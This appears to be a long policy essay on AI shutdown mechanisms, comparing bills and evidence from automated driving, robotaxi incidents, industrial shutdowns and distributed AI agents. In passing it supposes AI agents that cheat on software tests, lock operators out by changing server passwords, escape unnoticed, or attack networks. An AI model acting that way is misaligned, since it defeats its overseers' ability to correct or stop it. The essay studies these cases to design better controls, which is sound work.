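Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. The last of these criticisms is the strongest when applied to the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill names the department that decides, and its four actions give at least a rough idea of what stops. But its definition of an incident is broad enough to include an agent that cheats on a software test, and may still exclude a real attack on another company.

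*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why a single shutdown mechanism is not enough. Closing an account may be enough to block a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several companies to act together. The company with technical control may be a cloud provider or a network operator. Broader shutdowns also disrupt more unrelated work.

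The 2026 federal bill is weaker on this point than SB 1047, which placed a shutdown duty on operators of computing clusters as well as developers. The federal bill covers companies that operate a model or a product built on one, so a company that only rents out the chips would apparently have no duty.

In *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way*, the communication scholar Trent Wintermeier objects to the metaphor because it hides how the models work and how they get out of control. The word "switch" does suggest a single device with two positions. The bill's text is better than its title here, because it includes several actions and proposes a scale of responses. But a legislator who has voted for a "kill switch" may well feel that the problem is solved, which is the kind of false security Newsom worried about in 2024.

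The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked its operators out. A shutdown command that depends on those servers would be useless. Machinery regulators had the same worry about robot controllers, so they required a stop that does not depend on the controller. The scenario therefore supports having an independent stop, which the bill does not expressly require, rather than having none.

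An attacker who gained control of an independent stop could cut off every hospital and business that relies on the model. The stop becomes a more attractive target as more people use the model. This is a serious objection to a badly protected stop, and a legal duty to build one should include a duty to secure it. However, companies already hold equivalent controls over their own services, so a similar target exists even without the law.

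The risk that officials will misuse the power to order a shutdown is harder to answer. In June a government department made two products unavailable to everyone without publishing its order or disclosing a specific finding. Under the bill, the department would have to give its reasons to Congress and defend them in court, but only after the shutdown, while the company was losing customers. A hostile administration could do a great deal of damage in that time. But this objection applies only to official orders. A legislature that took it seriously could still pass a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their models, without giving officials the power to order a shutdown, as California's did in 2024.

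The remaining objection is that a national law cannot control models in other countries. The headline of Hale's article quotes a warning that superintelligences created in the United States would still "steamroll" Britain. A British minister could order data centres in Britain to stop running a model, but not those in Texas. The objection is much weaker for a law in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. In June, an order from Washington withdrew Fable 5 from users in every country, and users outside the United States had no say in when it came back.

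## Whether people intervene in time

Regulators disagree about how far to rely on people. The rules for Level 3 cars and most drones depend on someone acting when the machine needs help, while the rules for driverless vehicles and fenced robots have equipment make urgent stops. Critics of relying on people say that those with little to do stop paying attention. Defenders answer that people respond well enough if they get a clear warning and enough time. Most of the evidence comes from cars, because researchers can put a driver in a simulator and time the response.

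### Takeover times in the simulator

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself along a motorway. The volunteer may read, watch a film or monitor the road. Then an alert signals the volunteer to take over, or an obstacle appears, and a computer records how long the volunteer takes to steer, brake or press a button.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied non-emergency handovers, such as a planned motorway exit. Its 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper. The simulated car travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h), and requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and those reading the newspaper were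 slower and more variable. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 m in 25.7 seconds.

The slowest driver could perhaps have acted much sooner, since nobody was in danger. People seem to use the time they have. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites one experiment in which drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, and another in which drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds.

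Their review combines 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across all the experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. By comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment, the review also estimated what speeds people up or slows them down:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
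| --- | --- |
| A long time available instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s faster |

(The figures for closed eyes and audible requests rest on five or fewer experiments each.)

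A law on takeover has to work for the slowest drivers as well as the average one. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their averages cannot establish how much time is safe. Some experiments also left out participants who never responded, which makes their average takeover times too low. As in tests of medical devices, participants expect something to happen, which may make them faster, but they also know that a simulated crash can't hurt them, which may make them slower. Simulator studies are therefore good evidence that holding a phone delays drivers, but much weaker evidence of how long a driver would take on an ordinary trip.

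Data from real roads do not settle this either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers. That is less than half the simulator average, but those drivers were presumably testers whose job was to watch the road.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

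An international standard defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang and colleagues point out that researchers interpret the start of manual driving in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for instance with both hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

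Neither measure shows that the driver has understood the traffic. A driver who looks up from a book and jerks the wheel has taken over by either measure, even if there is a lorry alongside. In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who were short of time or mentally busy responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. Driving steadily again can take much longer than taking over. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control.

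The articles in the 2026 review recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds' notice. On average, drivers in those experiments made their first input after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended notice left a margin of another 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to wait at least 10 seconds after its transition demand before it starts to stop itself. That is slightly longer than the 8.65-second average, but shorter than the 15 seconds that a 2024 experiment suggested for a car travelling at only 60 km/h, and far shorter than the time Merat's drivers needed to steer steadily.

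This matters less than it seems to for a slow driver, because the car eventually stops itself. The ten seconds give much less protection to a driver who takes over quickly but badly. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds while looking at the road can end the automated driving at once and lose the other eight seconds. Regulation 157 forbids the car from switching automatically to partial assistance, though it could in principle keep helping with the steering for a while.

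Too much notice can also make takeovers worse. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the notice exceeds what the driver needs, then worsen when it becomes excessive, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. This would suit drivers better than one fixed number, but the prediction may be wrong for the drowsy driver who most needs the time, and it is harder for an approval authority to check than a fixed ten seconds, which needs only a stopwatch. A fixed minimum that lets makers give more notice seems safer for now.

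### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from video of the operator:

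| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, registers an unknown stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
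| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
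| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second.

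Nobody could have used an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator reacted quickly, taking about one second from looking up to turning the wheel, but had no warning in the previous five seconds. About 19 minutes earlier, when the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, the same operator took control within three seconds. A similar response to an alert at first detection would have left 2.6 seconds, in which the car would cover about 52 m. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 22 m. But a car that sounded an alert for everything it detected would do so constantly, and this car's system did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before the crash.

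The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Uber's deadly self-driving car crash or make it less severe. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The board called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber's test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. The company had recently cut the crew from two operators to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. It could not give investigators any record of when it had done phone checks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

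Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Even so, ordinary automatic braking looks like a better backup in this case than the person behind the wheel.

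One crash is not enough to establish how often operators miss a hazard. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator did take over to avoid an oncoming vehicle, but hit a parked car. Still, the findings from Tempe rule out some simple explanations. The board found no sign of fatigue or intoxication in the operator, who had completed a three-week training course and could have taken control by touching the brake.

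### Crashes with Autopilot engaged

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

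For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten in 19 of those. Drivers in most of the simulator experiments responded in less time than that. Yet among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or did not brake at all.

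The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's checks on driver engagement. At an earlier stage of the investigation, The Drive reported on 11 crashes in which the cars had detected hands on the wheel, but the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash. A hand on the wheel is evidently poor proof that the driver is watching the road. Four of the 11 cars never issued an attention warning.

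Some drivers overrode the system without realising it. In 55 crashes in the more detailed part of the review, the driver's steering appeared to switch off Autosteer, the steering function, while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane, and in 43 of these cases it crashed in less than five seconds. These crashes support Regulation 157's ban on such partial handovers in Level 3 cars. Deliberate overrides can also end in crashes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas case in which a driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, overriding Autopilot, and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman.

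NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems because it combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver persisted, which may discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Comparable systems paused steering assistance while the driver steered, then resumed it.

These figures cannot give a failure rate, because the review looked at crashes and so left out every driver who braked in time. Tesla also learns about crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device fires, which happens in only about 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States. The crash records can show how interventions fail, and they are more convincing evidence of this than simulator studies because the drivers' own lives were at stake.

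Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy was a software update that gave drivers more warnings, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough*. Teslarati reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could also lose the use of Autosteer. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation, citing 20 crashes after the update and its own preliminary tests (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy was a setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. It was off by default on cars already sold, but drivers could switch it on or off, and NHTSA testers found that they could do so while driving.

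By January 2026 Tesla had updated the software in 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers of those cars pay more attention, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on that question.

### A marked button that nobody pressed

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. According to Perez, who draws on press reports, surveillance video shows that riders passed for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. Two people pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

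Neither slow reactions nor the boredom of a long shift can explain why the riders didn't press the button, which needed no skill or permission. Perhaps they did not notice it, did not connect it with what they saw, or assumed that someone else would act. Such inaction is unusual in at least one related setting. Perez cites a study of surveillance footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The death is therefore weak evidence of how often escalator stop buttons go unused in emergencies. But it shows that a stop can meet the legal requirements for marking, be open to everyone and still go unused, because the law allowed every rider to press it without making any of them responsible for doing so.

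### Oversight as cover, and the person who takes the blame

A legal duty to let people intervene could do more harm than good if they often fail to do so. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies still reassure people, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have had to reject, on the grounds that an official will catch the mistakes. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

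Green was writing about officials who often have hours or days to review a computer's recommendations. Their usual mistake is to agree too readily, whereas a driver's is to look away. But his argument also fits the Tempe crash well. Uber could hold back its car's emergency braking only because an operator was supposed to brake instead, so having a person in the car made a weaker machine seem acceptable. That is a strong reason to require good automatic braking as well as an operator, but not much of a reason to remove the operator from a test car, since doing so would not have saved Herzberg.

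In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame despite having had limited control over the failure. The operator then protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which attention settled on the operators and pilots.

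In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. The board's chair called the errors of both the operator and the car "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to Smart Cities Dive. Prosecutors had said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

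Elish's idea explains only part of this case. The operator had a working brake, clear instructions and enough time to intervene, but was streaming a television show. The idea fits better where a person follows the rules and still fails, as with a Tesla driver whose car counted a hand on the wheel as attention. Somebody has to be answerable or nobody will bother to watch, but the threat of blame does little to prevent a lapse that people do not notice while it is happening.

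### What might help people intervene

Defenders of override requirements can accept most of this evidence and propose changing the conditions under which people supervise machines. Better alerts are the cheapest improvement. Sound and vibration clearly work better than a dashboard light, but Zhang and colleagues expect new kinds of alert to make people respond only slightly faster, and no alert can warn of a danger that the system has not recognised.

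Monitoring the driver addresses that gap, because a camera can detect that someone is looking at a phone whether or not there is a hazard ahead. After the crash, Uber added real-time monitoring and brought back the second operator, and the NTSB said these changes began to address Uber's lack of oversight. Zhang and colleagues would go further and ban handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent, letting drivers use a mounted screen instead. This modest restriction has decent evidence behind it, and the Level 3 rules could adopt it while still letting drivers do other things.

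The case for training is weaker. People responded about a second faster to their second takeover than to their first, but both usually happened in the same experiment, so this does not show that the benefit lasts for months. Training also teaches people how to respond, which the Tempe operator already knew how to do.

Fewer systems per person should help as well, although the proposed American drone rule would let one coordinator oversee several aircraft. But one machine per person isn't necessarily the best ratio. The Tempe operator had only one car to watch and very little to do. If each machine needs help once every ten hours, for three minutes each time, a supervisor with 20 machines gets two requests an hour and is busy for six minutes of that hour. Roughly one request in ten then arrives while the supervisor is dealing with another. With 100 machines, the supervisor is busy half the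 time, and about half the requests have to wait. These figures assume that the machines don't all need help at once.

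## Whether stopping leaves people safer

When a person or the software stops a robot arm in time, the danger usually ends. Critics of broad stop duties argue that stopping other machines can injure someone or shift the danger to people who had nothing to do with the machine. Some of the best evidence comes from two events in San Francisco, one involving a single driverless taxi and the other a whole fleet.

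### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise said the robotaxi could not have avoided hitting her. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi detected the woman and stopped, but classified the crash as a side impact. It then pulled over with her pinned between its wheels and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

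General Motors hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why its Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors: the car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. As a result, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

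Rules on the minimal risk condition encourage pulling over, which is usually sensible because another vehicle may run into a car that has stopped in a live lane. But when someone may be under the car, any movement can kill them. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact, but Cruise's car did it after a very different accident. The woman would have been safer under a cruder policy that keeps the car still after any contact with a person until a human has checked. That policy would also leave more cars blocking the road while they wait for an answer.

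California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had told some regulators that the car stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it then dragged her. According to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), the company paused driverless rides in all its markets and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later shut down.

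At the time, the DMV's only sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit. Under rules adopted in April 2026, it can instead limit a company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. This lets the department deal with a fault that appears only in heavy rain, for example, without taking every car off the road.

### Waiting for an answer in the dark

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, the city's largest robotaxi service, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then goes in turn. If a car's software was uncertain, it sent a remote worker a request to confirm that the car could proceed, and the car stayed stopped until the worker replied.

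This worked for the first few hours. From about 5 p.m., according to Waymo (2026), the cars sent far more requests than usual and the answers took longer. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes repeat stops by the same car and stops in ordinary congestion, so some reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars stalled. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

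Cars can wait a long time for help when requests only slightly exceed what remote workers can handle. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request takes a minute, 70 workers can answer 70 a minute. If 77 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by seven a minute. After half an hour, 210 cars are waiting, and a new request takes three minutes to reach a worker. A ratio that works on a normal day can therefore fail when a single event makes many cars request help at once.

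The cars that waited were probably safer for it, since a wrong guess at a dark junction could kill someone. They had also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) points out. But other people bore much of the cost of the waiting. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which describes three obstructed emergency responses:

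- Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire engine's route to a working fire, and a dispatcher who rang the company about it was still on hold ten minutes after the call.

Dispatchers rang Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Stationary cars also blocked public transport in at least seven places, holding up one vehicle for 41 minutes.

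The city cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It did not report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined to tell a March 2026 hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The evidence shows that cautious stops can put other people at risk, but it cannot show that the city would have been safer if the cars had driven on without asking.

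Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly either. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Waymo had to direct the cars to park out of the way and then return them to its depots in waves.

Waymo's software can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), company representatives also said at the hearing that Waymo had improved staffing for major incidents, but they could not say how many people it had added.

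These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake might disrupt the cars in some other way and could also damage the phone network. San Francisco therefore wants state regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and to test them in exercises with local agencies. That seems right, because an approval process that examines how one car behaves could easily miss what happens when hundreds stop together.

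### What emergency crews may order

California had already legislated on blocked emergency crews. Its legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024, but the main duties began only on 1 July 2026, six months after the power cut. The text published by FindLaw gives officials several ways to deal with a driverless car:

| What the official does | What the company must do | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls the emergency line | Have a remote operator answer | 30 seconds |
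| Uses the voice link on the car | Connect the official to a remote operator | 30 seconds |
| Sends an "emergency geofencing message" naming an area | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes |
| Uses the manual override in the car | Give police and firefighters access and training, if the car has an override | None |

The law requires the remote operator to be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. During the power cut, crews mostly needed cars moved out of the way rather than stopped.

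A company can meet the time limits even if its cars do not move promptly. It complies with the two-minute rule by sending the direction, even if its cars then take 15 minutes to leave because the road is jammed. An operator who answers within 30 seconds may have no way to move a car whose software has failed. The San Francisco Fire Department told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes could not move a stalled car, so firefighters had to do it.

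The California DMV's April 2026 rules put these duties into the permit system. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside a restricted zone must leave and no others may enter, and a company whose cars break this rule can face restrictions or suspension. Each year, companies must also update the first responder plans that California has required since 2018.

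Whether anyone at the scene gets manual control depends on the car. Waymo's cars have a manual override, but Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel, and AB 1777 requires access to an override only if the vehicle already has one. The May 2026 version of another bill, SB 1246, would have required a manual override in every driverless commercial vehicle, so that trained people could disable the vehicle, put it in neutral and push it aside. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of that version, warned that federal vehicle law might preempt such a state design rule. A later version offered manufacturers an alternative to installing an override, according to the California State Assembly. In the text summarised by CalMatters, the company's remote staff have extra duties for vehicles without manual controls.

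This compromise avoids a clash with federal law, but it makes crews depend on a phone or data connection for the vehicles they cannot drive themselves. A mechanical release that puts the vehicle in neutral would work without a steering wheel or a network connection.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The May version had allowed a fine for interfering with an emergency, however short the delay. The committee considered fixed arrival times for technicians unrealistic in city traffic. That is a fair point, but someone in cardiac arrest can die long before 30 minutes have passed. The fine probably works better as an incentive to hire enough staff than as a limit on harm.

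The May version also required one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles. The 829 cars in the blacked-out area would have needed about 166 workers. The committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervise best with about five vehicles and can handle brief surges of up to nine. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene. But the study's volunteers watched the vehicles continuously, while Waymo's workers answer questions as they arrive, so the ideal ratio may be different.

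### Shutting down in the right order

In a chemical plant, a badly chosen stop can do much more harm than blocking a street. In some reactors, two chemicals combine and give off heat, which pumped water carries away. Cutting all the power stops the pump, but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. If the mixture then warms by 3°C a minute, it takes 20 minutes to climb from 80°C to a safety limit of 140°C. In practice it would probably take less, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. Beyond the limit, the vessel may burst or vent toxic gas.

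An orderly shutdown of this reactor might go as follows:

1. Close the feed valves so that no more chemicals enter.
2. Keep the cooling and stirring on until the reaction has died down.
3. Release the remaining pressure into equipment that captures or burns the gas.
4. Turn off the pumps and isolate the power.

Plants have other protections in case operators do not do this in time. Perez describes several layers, beginning with an operator who responds to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors, control logic and valves brings the plant to its safe state once a measurement crosses a set threshold. Relief valves and physical containment come last. Engineers commonly design the automatic system so that losing power or a signal also moves the plant towards the safe state. In the reactor above, one spring could close the feed valve and another could open a supply of cooling water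 from a raised tank.

American law also recognizes that stopping abruptly can be dangerous. Even when a federal court halts work because of an imminent danger, the statute requires that it allow for stopping "in a safe and orderly manner". But an orderly shutdown helps only if a person or an automatic system starts it early enough. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar drainage problem, and the toxic gas that escaped killed four workers.

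Whether stopping a machine makes people safer also depends on the state in which it is left. On 5 July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept supplied with air. That locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, but nobody present realised that the engine was helping to hold the train. The air slowly leaked out of the brakes, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada's regulators responded with rules on how to secure an unattended train.

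### When a widely used AI model disappears

Withdrawing an AI model can interrupt services that people rely on, although it does not release gas or cause an explosion. A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' notes, and a bank might use one to spot fraud. If the model were suddenly withdrawn, staff would have to do this work by hand, perhaps with fewer colleagues than they had before the model was introduced. Everyone affected would need help at the same time, as in the San Francisco power cut.

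The clearest real case is weak evidence of how much harm a shutdown could do. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the June 2026 directive led Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. Few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it by then, and the directive did not cover the company's earlier models. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years could do more harm. Mythos 5, which Anthropic withdrew at the same time, may have been the greater loss, since its users were defending computer systems and running infrastructure.

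A stop can also cause economic harm that continues after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the ban may not have been the only cause.

A more immediate problem is that taking a model offline can interrupt an agent partway through a task. If the agent is moving a pharmacy's prescription records to a new database, half the records may be in each place, with nobody sure which are current. A staged withdrawal could block new tasks, let running ones reach a safe stopping point, and tell users what remains unfinished before stopping the model. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it similarly let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

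The extra time is harmful if the agent itself is the danger. Ten more minutes would let an agent attacking a company's network steal more data. Developers therefore need an immediate stop as well as a staged one, much as machine builders use both category 0 and category 1 stops. Somebody also has to choose quickly which stop to use, perhaps before anyone understands what the agent is doing.

Moving users to an earlier version is the most promising answer to the objection that withdrawal does harm. Some of the technology already exists, since Fable 5 diverted some sensitive requests to a weaker model. For many everyday tasks, such as drafting letters or summarising documents, last year's model would be a tolerable substitute for a few weeks. It can also run on the chips freed by the withdrawal.

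Sending everyone to rival companies is harder. If three equally large providers each use 70% of their capacity and one withdraws its model, the other two would need 105% of their combined capacity to serve everybody, so some users would get slow answers or none.

An earlier version would not solve every problem, however:

- **It may share the fault.** If attackers have found a way past safeguards that both versions use, the older model may be vulnerable too, though it could do less damage. If they control the developer's servers, neither version is safe to run there.
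- **It may not do the job.** Software built around the new model may depend on abilities that the old one lacks, or on the exact format of its answers. The worst failures would be quiet ones, such as an older model that misses a drug interaction the newer one would have caught.
- **It may not be ready.** A developer that has retired the older version needs time to load it and check its safeguards, and customers need to have tried it beforehand.

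A fallback of this kind therefore weakens the objection considerably where the old model is good enough and customers have tested the switch. The objection remains strong for services that cannot tolerate worse answers, and for services whose stoppage endangers people whichever model is available. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent or switching to an earlier model would not refill the reservoirs, because the plants take days to recover. The water company would need stored supplies and staff who can restart the plants without AI.

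## Whether a distributed AI system can be stopped from outside

A technician can stop a factory robot by locking a single switch in the off position, because all of the robot's power runs through it. An AI agent has no such switch. The model that makes its decisions may run in one company's data centre and the program that carries them out in another's, while its accounts are held with a bank, a shop and an email provider. Each of these companies can usually stop only part of what the agent does.

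### Where someone could step in

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model's output down to the power supply. The list should also include user accounts, copies of the model at cloud providers, and downloaded weights.

| What someone could stop | Who usually controls it | What can carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | The developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
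| A user's account | The company that sells access | Other accounts, including new ones the same person opens |
| The agent's tools and credentials (its passwords and digital keys) | The business using the agent, and the services it logs in to | The agent's program, which may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or its cloud provider | The model, and any copy of the program on another server |
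| Copies of the model at cloud providers | The cloud provider, under its contract with the developer | Copies at other providers |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever has the file | Every other copy |
| The chips | The data centre's owner; in some proposals, the chip maker or a regulator | Work on other chips |
| The power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | Work at other sites |

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent starts paying forged invoices. If the developer stops inference, the agent makes no new decisions, but the payments it has already scheduled still go out. Shutting down the agent's program doesn't stop those payments either. Stopping the model's servers would also cut off every other customer. The bank can freeze the account and stop the payments at once, though the agent keeps running and may find another way to pay. The bank probably knows the least about AI,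 but it can limit the loss fastest and with the least disruption to others. None of these measures reverses a payment that has already gone through.

None of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey requires the companies that share a distributed AI system to stop it together. The EU's AI Act does require makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but only so that the maker can comply with the act. It does not specify what they must do for each other when the system has to stop.

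Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together voluntarily to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. One participant said later that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation worked tolerably against a worm that nobody profited from hosting, but it might not work when stopping an AI system would cost one of the companies a large customer.

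### Weights that anyone can download

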